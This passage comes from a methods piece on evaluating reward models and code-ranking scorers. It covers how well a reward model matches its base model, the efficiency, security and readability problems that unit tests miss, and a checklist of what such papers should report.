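The match between the scorer and the model it trains can matter more than the scorer's quality. Malik and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Once a reward model scored about 50 on RewardBench 2, a higher score made little difference to the trained model. But a reward model built from a different branch of the trained model's family could give much worse results, even with one of the highest benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead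 of downloading the reward model.

### Code that passes its tests but is still bad

The best-worst gap and the top-scored failure rate count all programs that pass the tests as equally good, even though some may run better or be easier to maintain than others.

Efficiency is the easiest difference to miss with small test inputs. A common function for computing Fibonacci numbers calls itself twice at each step. It makes 177 calls to compute the 10th number and about 41 billion to compute the 50th, while a simple loop needs about 50 steps for the 50th. Both programs pass a test that checks only the 10th number. Contest tests usually have a time limit and large inputs, but many tests for everyday code do not.

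Security problems can stay hidden in the same way. A program might build a database query by pasting a user's name into its text. This works for every ordinary name in the tests, but an attacker could type part of a query instead and read other people's data. A scorer that ranked this program above a safe one would do no worse on either check.

Unit tests also don't measure readability. Moon and colleagues' padded programs contain up to eight functions that nothing calls, but behave exactly like the originals. A scorer that prefers the padded version will therefore look just as good as one that prefers the clean version, and may look better if it is more accurate on other problems.

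A researcher can measure these qualities separately on problems where several candidates pass. For example, the researcher could compare the running time of the highest-scored passing program with that of a random passing program, or have security reviewers check both. Restricting the comparison to passing programs keeps a scorer from getting credit for choosing fast programs that give wrong answers.

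### What to report

Viola recommends publishing the full table of scores and outcomes, since readers can then calculate the loss for the decision they actually face. For sampled code, that means each candidate's score and test results. A paper that reports how well a scorer ranks programs should also include:

- the generator, its temperature, the problems and their release dates, and any overlap with the scorer's training data
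- the number of candidates sampled per problem, the group size used for selection, and the share of problems with both correct and incorrect candidates
- the pass rates of a random pick and a perfect pick, along with simple baselines such as a majority vote or the shortest program
- the pass rates of the top-scored and bottom-scored candidates as separate figures, and the rule for breaking ties
- the top-scored failure rate, divided into selection errors and problems with no correct candidate
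- the number and source of the reference tests, whether the same tests labelled the scorer's training data, and the results of a hand audit
- confidence intervals from resampling whole problems, with paired differences when comparing two scorers
- for a scorer that can reject every candidate, the failure rate at several minimum scores and the share of problems that still get a program at each
- for a scorer meant as a training reward, the results of an actual training run
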